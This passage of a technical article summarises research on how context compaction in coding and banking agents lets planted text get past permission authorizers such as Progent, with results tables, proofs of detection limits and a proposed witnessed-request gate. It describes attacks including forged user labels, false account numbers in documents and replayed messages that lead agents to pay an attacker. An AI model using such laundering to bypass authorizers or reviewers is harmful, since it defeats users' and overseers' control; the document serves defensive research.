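Progent as published is less exposed to this than the version in the experiments. It normally derives its policy once per session, before any compaction. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new policy for each request because a fixed policy can't cover what the user asks for later. In 60 sessions with two requests and no attack, the agent completed the second task 7 times with a fixed policy and 41 times with a new one. Shi and colleagues also designed Progent to seek approval for any added permission, but the new policies in these experiments took effect without approval. The findings therefore apply to a version developers might well build for long sessions rather than Progent's original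 design.

### Where harnesses put the summary

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, another programming agent. In every one, the summary became the latest user message. The large number adds little evidence, since each agent uses the same code to place every summary. Eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI, OpenHands and LangChain, also have code that makes the summary the latest user message, which is more informative.

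The Codex figure covers only compaction on the user's own machine. OpenAI also offers compaction on its servers, which returns an encrypted item that people can't read, according to OpenAI's *Compaction*.

Fei and colleagues tested whether the position of the summary matters, using banking tasks from AgentDojo and a follow-up message asking the agent to continue. They varied the text that Progent received as the user's request.

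| What Progent read as the request | Policy gained permissions | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| The follow-up alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary and the follow-up | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The follow-up, with the summary stored as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The last two rows used the same kind of summary, so the summary's position caused the change in the policy. In a larger test, planted instructions that Progent had blocked succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 for an agent with no authorizer. A repeat of the Progent test gave 26 successes. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, wrote these summaries and ran the agent.

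The summary's position also affected other defences. With Spotlighting, the agent made the attacker's transfer in 34 of 64 cases when the summary was a user message and in 5 of 64 when it was a marked tool result. CaMeL, which attaches permissions to individual values rather than to the whole request, let the attack through in 3 of 36 cases.

A summary can also attribute text to the wrong speaker. Some harnesses send the summariser the whole conversation as one string, with written labels to show who is speaking. An attacker can put a forged user label in a file or web page. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this with a forged approval, using 15 runs for each harness. Summaries from five harnesses that flatten the conversation this way credited the approval to the user in 87% to 100% of runs. Summaries from four harnesses that keep each message's role in a separate field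 never did.

Codex and Gemini CLI were among those four. Their summaries could correctly describe the planted text as coming from a document, but both harnesses then insert the whole summary as a user message. Protecting the labels in the summariser's input therefore solves only part of the problem.

### What the summary has to keep

For a policy to name the attacker's account, the account number usually has to survive compaction. Fei and colleagues prove this with a retention bound. Let $x$ be an identifier that the attacker chose, such as an account number, and let $\ell$ be the maximum length of the policy in characters. Then

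$$\Pr[\text{the policy names } x] \le \ell^2\,2^{-h}$$

where $h$ is the min-entropy of $x$, given the text that the authorizer read. Min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. If the possible values have probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the formula in NIST's *min-entropy* is

$$h = -\log_2 \max_i p_i.$$

A random 20-digit number has a min-entropy of about 66 bits, because the best guess has a $10^{-20}$ chance of being right. If the policy has at most 2,000 characters, the bound is $2{,}000^2 \times 10^{-20}$, or $4 \times 10^{-14}$.

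If the summary has dropped $x$, the model that writes the policy can only guess it. A policy of $\ell$ characters contains at most $\ell^2$ different passages, and each has a chance of at most $2^{-h}$ of being $x$, so the chance that the policy contains $x$ is at most $\ell^2 2^{-h}$. This bound is too loose to be useful for short identifiers. For a random six-digit number it comes to 4, although a probability can't exceed 1. The proof assumes that the list of available tools gives no clue to $x$, so it doesn't cover an attacker who registers a malicious tool and wants the policy to permit it by name.

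The experiments agree with the bound. Of 1,472 summaries, 918 had dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the 918 resulting policies named it.

Leaving account numbers out of summaries does not always stop a policy from permitting the attacker's transfer, because a policy can allow payments without restricting the recipient. Of 410 banking policies derived from summaries without the account number, 78 were open in this way. When Fei and colleagues ran agents under such policies, the agents completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 cases, each time after reading the planted text again. With a compaction prompt designed to suppress identifiers, the transfer was still permitted in 41% of banking cases.

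### Flagged instructions and unflagged records

If the summary keeps the account number, a warning beside it makes policies much less likely to name it. Policies named the attacker's identifier in 7 of 230 cases where the summary contained a word such as "suspicious" or "injection", and in 349 of 536 where it did not. The warning itself accounts for part of this difference. When Fei and colleagues added only a one-sentence warning to existing summaries, the rate fell from 61% to 39%.

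Products summarize the same event differently. Gemini CLI's compaction prompt usually produced a note that Progent had blocked the transfer, and the policy named the account in 3 of the 20 banking cases where the summary kept the account. OpenHands' prompt produced a list of pending work that included the transfer, and the policy named the account in 9 of 11 such cases.

Two stronger summarisers, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier. Fei and colleagues then replaced the instruction with data, such as a business notice that states an account number. On banking tasks, the same two models flagged only 11 of the 86 summaries that kept the account number.

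An instruction addressed to an AI model stands out because a genuine bank record or letter from a landlord hardly ever contains one, but a false account number looks just like a real one. Security researchers had already identified attacks that plant false information in agents' long-term memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a network guide that presents logging in at a fraudulent site as the standard procedure, which the agent then stores as fact.

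Sometimes the user has already supplied the correct value, so the authorizer shouldn't need the document at all. Fei and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account number as plain data.
3. The harness compacts the session.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

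The table shows how often the resulting policy permitted a payment to the attacker's account. Two different models wrote policies from the same summaries.

| Source of the policy | GPT-4o wrote the policy | GPT-5.5 wrote the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, when the notice contained only data | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| Summary, when the notice contained an instruction | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
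| The user's own messages, when the notice contained only data | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The retention bound predicts the zeros in the last row, since the attacker's account appears nowhere in the user's messages. The 91% and 59% measure how often the policies permitted a payment to the attacker, not how often one occurred. When GPT-5.4-mini acted on the summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 cases under the summary-derived policies. Under policies derived from the user's own words, it tried to pay the attacker 34 times, and the authorizer blocked every attempt.

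The attack also worked on summaries written by a real product, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5.5. The summaries correctly described the false account as the one in the notice, but included no warning about it. In 4 of 5 sessions, the policy derived from the summary still permitted changing the rent payment to that account. Claude Code doesn't use Progent, so Fei and colleagues generated these policies separately. The test therefore doesn't show that Claude Code itself would have paid.

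### How far text alone can separate real from forged

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on catching false records for any text-only system, meaning one that receives text with no independent information about who wrote each part. A summariser followed by a model that writes policies is such a system, so the limit still applies if the summariser improves.

Let $t$ be everything the system reads, including one record that contains an account number. $P_L$ is the probability distribution of $t$ when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ is the distribution when the attacker did. The total variation distance between them is

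$$\mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A) = \max_E |P_L(E) - P_A(E)|$$

where $E$ can be any set of possible texts. In words, it is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any feature that a reader could look for. It is 0 if genuine and forged records are statistically identical and 1 if a reader can always tell them apart. Suppose that every genuine notice has a correctly formatted reference number, that 90% of forged ones do too, and that the two are otherwise identical. The distance is then 0.1.

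Write $p_L$ for the probability that the policy permits a payment to the account in a genuine record, and $p_A$ for the same probability with a forged one. The text-only bound is

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

If the distance is 0.1 and the authorizer admits genuine records 95% of the time, it must admit forged ones at least $0.95 - 0.1 = 85\%$ of the time. If the distance is zero, the authorizer admits both equally often.

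The proof has three steps:

1. Let $g(t)$ be the probability that the system permits the payment after reading $t$. The system sees only the text, so $g$ is the same function whoever wrote the record.
2. The two rates are averages of $g$, so $p_L - p_A = \sum_t \bigl(P_L(t) - P_A(t)\bigr)\,g(t)$.
3. Since $g(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when $g(t)$ is 1 for every text that is likelier to be genuine and 0 for every other text. The sum then equals the total variation distance.

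The third step also describes a system that reaches the bound. It would be hard to build, because it requires exact knowledge of both distributions, and the attacker can change one of them.

The bound restricts only the difference between the two rates. An authorizer can refuse every forged record if it also refuses every genuine one, and the policies derived from the user's own messages did this. They would also have refused a real landlord's new account until the user mentioned it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reached a similar conclusion in their informal argument about forged approvals.

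The bound explains why summarisers can't reliably flag false records, but it doesn't make the 91% inevitable. The user had stated the right account, so a model writing the policy could have permitted only that account. GPT-5.5 did so more often than GPT-4o, and a better model might do so even more often. That improvement wouldn't help when the account appears only in the document.

### The witnessed-request gate

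Fei and colleagues propose a design in which the agent still reads the summary, while the authorizer reads only what the user said, which a component called the witnessed-request gate supplies. This also fits Chen's conclusion that rule changes need a channel that conversation text can't imitate.

The gate uses integrity tags, as A2AS does. When user message number $i$ arrives, the harness computes a tag, or witness:

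$$w_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_1}(\text{session},\, i,\, \text{origin},\, \text{text}_i)$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, the function that produces the tag, and $K_1$ is a secret key. At compaction, a trusted program copies every witnessed message word for word into a list $R$ and tags the whole list:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_2}(\text{session},\, b,\, m,\, R)$$

Here $b$ is the number of the compaction and $m$ is the number of witnessed messages so far. Before the authorizer derives a new policy, the gate checks every witness, the order of the messages and whether the list is complete. If all the checks pass, it releases the user's messages. Otherwise it releases nothing and the authorizer permits no tool calls. Fei and colleagues call this property request integrity, which means that the authorizer receives exactly what the user said, complete and in order, or nothing.

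Each check stops an attack that the others would miss. Suppose the employee tells the email assistant to send the contract to Maria and later cancels the instruction.

| Check | Attack that succeeds without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Witness on each message | Adding a forged user message | A saved file contains an invented request to send the contract to the supplier |
| Order of the list | Replaying or reordering genuine messages | The request appears again after the cancellation |
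| Completeness | Leaving out a recent message | The cancellation is missing |

Because the gate keeps the original messages for the authorizer, their tags remain usable after compaction.

Dabirsiaghi tried to correct the summary instead. His software compares each statement that the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages, and relabels any that seem closer to untrusted text. It caught 77% of the forged approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. The corrected summary is safer for the agent to read, but an authorizer that relied on it would still receive almost a quarter of the forgeries.

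### Forty episodes and eight attacks

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Follow-up message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
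| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's own messages, without a summary | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full history | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate in the 40 episodes where the agent read a summary, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7.5%. The one attack that succeeded without a summary also succeeded in the run without compaction, so the gate didn't introduce it.

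The second row shows that moving the summary into a tool result worked about as well as the gate on these tasks. The gate did better in the rent test. When the authorizer saw only the final request to pay the rent, it no longer had the account the user had given, and its policy did not restrict the recipient in any session. With the gate, the authorizer still had the user's earlier message.

Fei and colleagues then tested the gate itself against eight attacks, each run on 76 banking transcripts. The attacks included replaying old messages, moving messages between records, changing their order and leaving out a cancellation. In all 608 trials, the authorizer received either the user's exact messages or nothing. This is good evidence that the software implements the design correctly, but weaker evidence about attacks that break the design's assumptions, such as theft of the keys.

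Checking the tags took less than half a millisecond per request.

### The simpler filter in Codex

OpenAI had already adopted a simpler version of the same idea. Codex can send risky actions to a reviewer, a second agent that approves or rejects them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who describe this system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, warn that it doesn't guarantee security. According to OpenAI, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, relevant tool calls with their results, and the proposed action.

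Since 15 October 2026, Codex has labelled compaction summaries as the assistant's words when it shows them to the reviewer. Fei and colleagues tested versions from before and after the change by editing saved summaries to say that the user was waiting for a payment to the attacker's account. The older version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the newer one approved none.

They also wrote their own filter based on OpenAI's rule, which passes on every user message except those marked as summaries. When the messages stayed inside one running program, the filter and the gate gave the authorizer the same text in all 40 episodes. If messages pass through a file that the agent can edit, such as a saved session, an attacker who controls the agent can use the file to replay an old request. The filter accepted replayed messages, but the gate refused them.

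Developers may therefore not need the tags. If the harness keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent can't write to, it can pass them straight to the authorizer, as Fei and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the gate leaves open

The gate protects only what the user says. If the employee tells the email assistant to send the contract to whatever address is in the meeting notes, the employee's words don't identify the recipient. The text-only bound still applies to that address unless something authenticates the notes, such as a signature from the system that stores them. In the 40 episodes, 5 or 6 of the gate's policies permitted the attacker's action when the agent read a summary, because the user's request hadn't specified the recipient.

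Text that the user pastes into a message also counts as the user's own words. If an employee copies the supplier's email into the conversation, its contents have the same standing as a request the employee typed.

An attacker can also use the gate to stop the agent. Anyone who gets the agent to damage its saved session can make a check fail, and the authorizer then blocks every tool call. Refusing a bank payment is better than sending it to the wrong account, but it is still a failure of availability. Fei and colleagues didn't measure how easily an attacker could cause this failure repeatedly.

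They tested the gate on replayed sessions, not in a working product, and they list long sessions among the conditions still to study. Long sessions could be a particular problem because the gate must forward every user message in full. After months of use, those messages might no longer fit in the context window of the model that writes the policy. If the harness summarised them, the authorizer would again have to rely on a model's account of what the user said.
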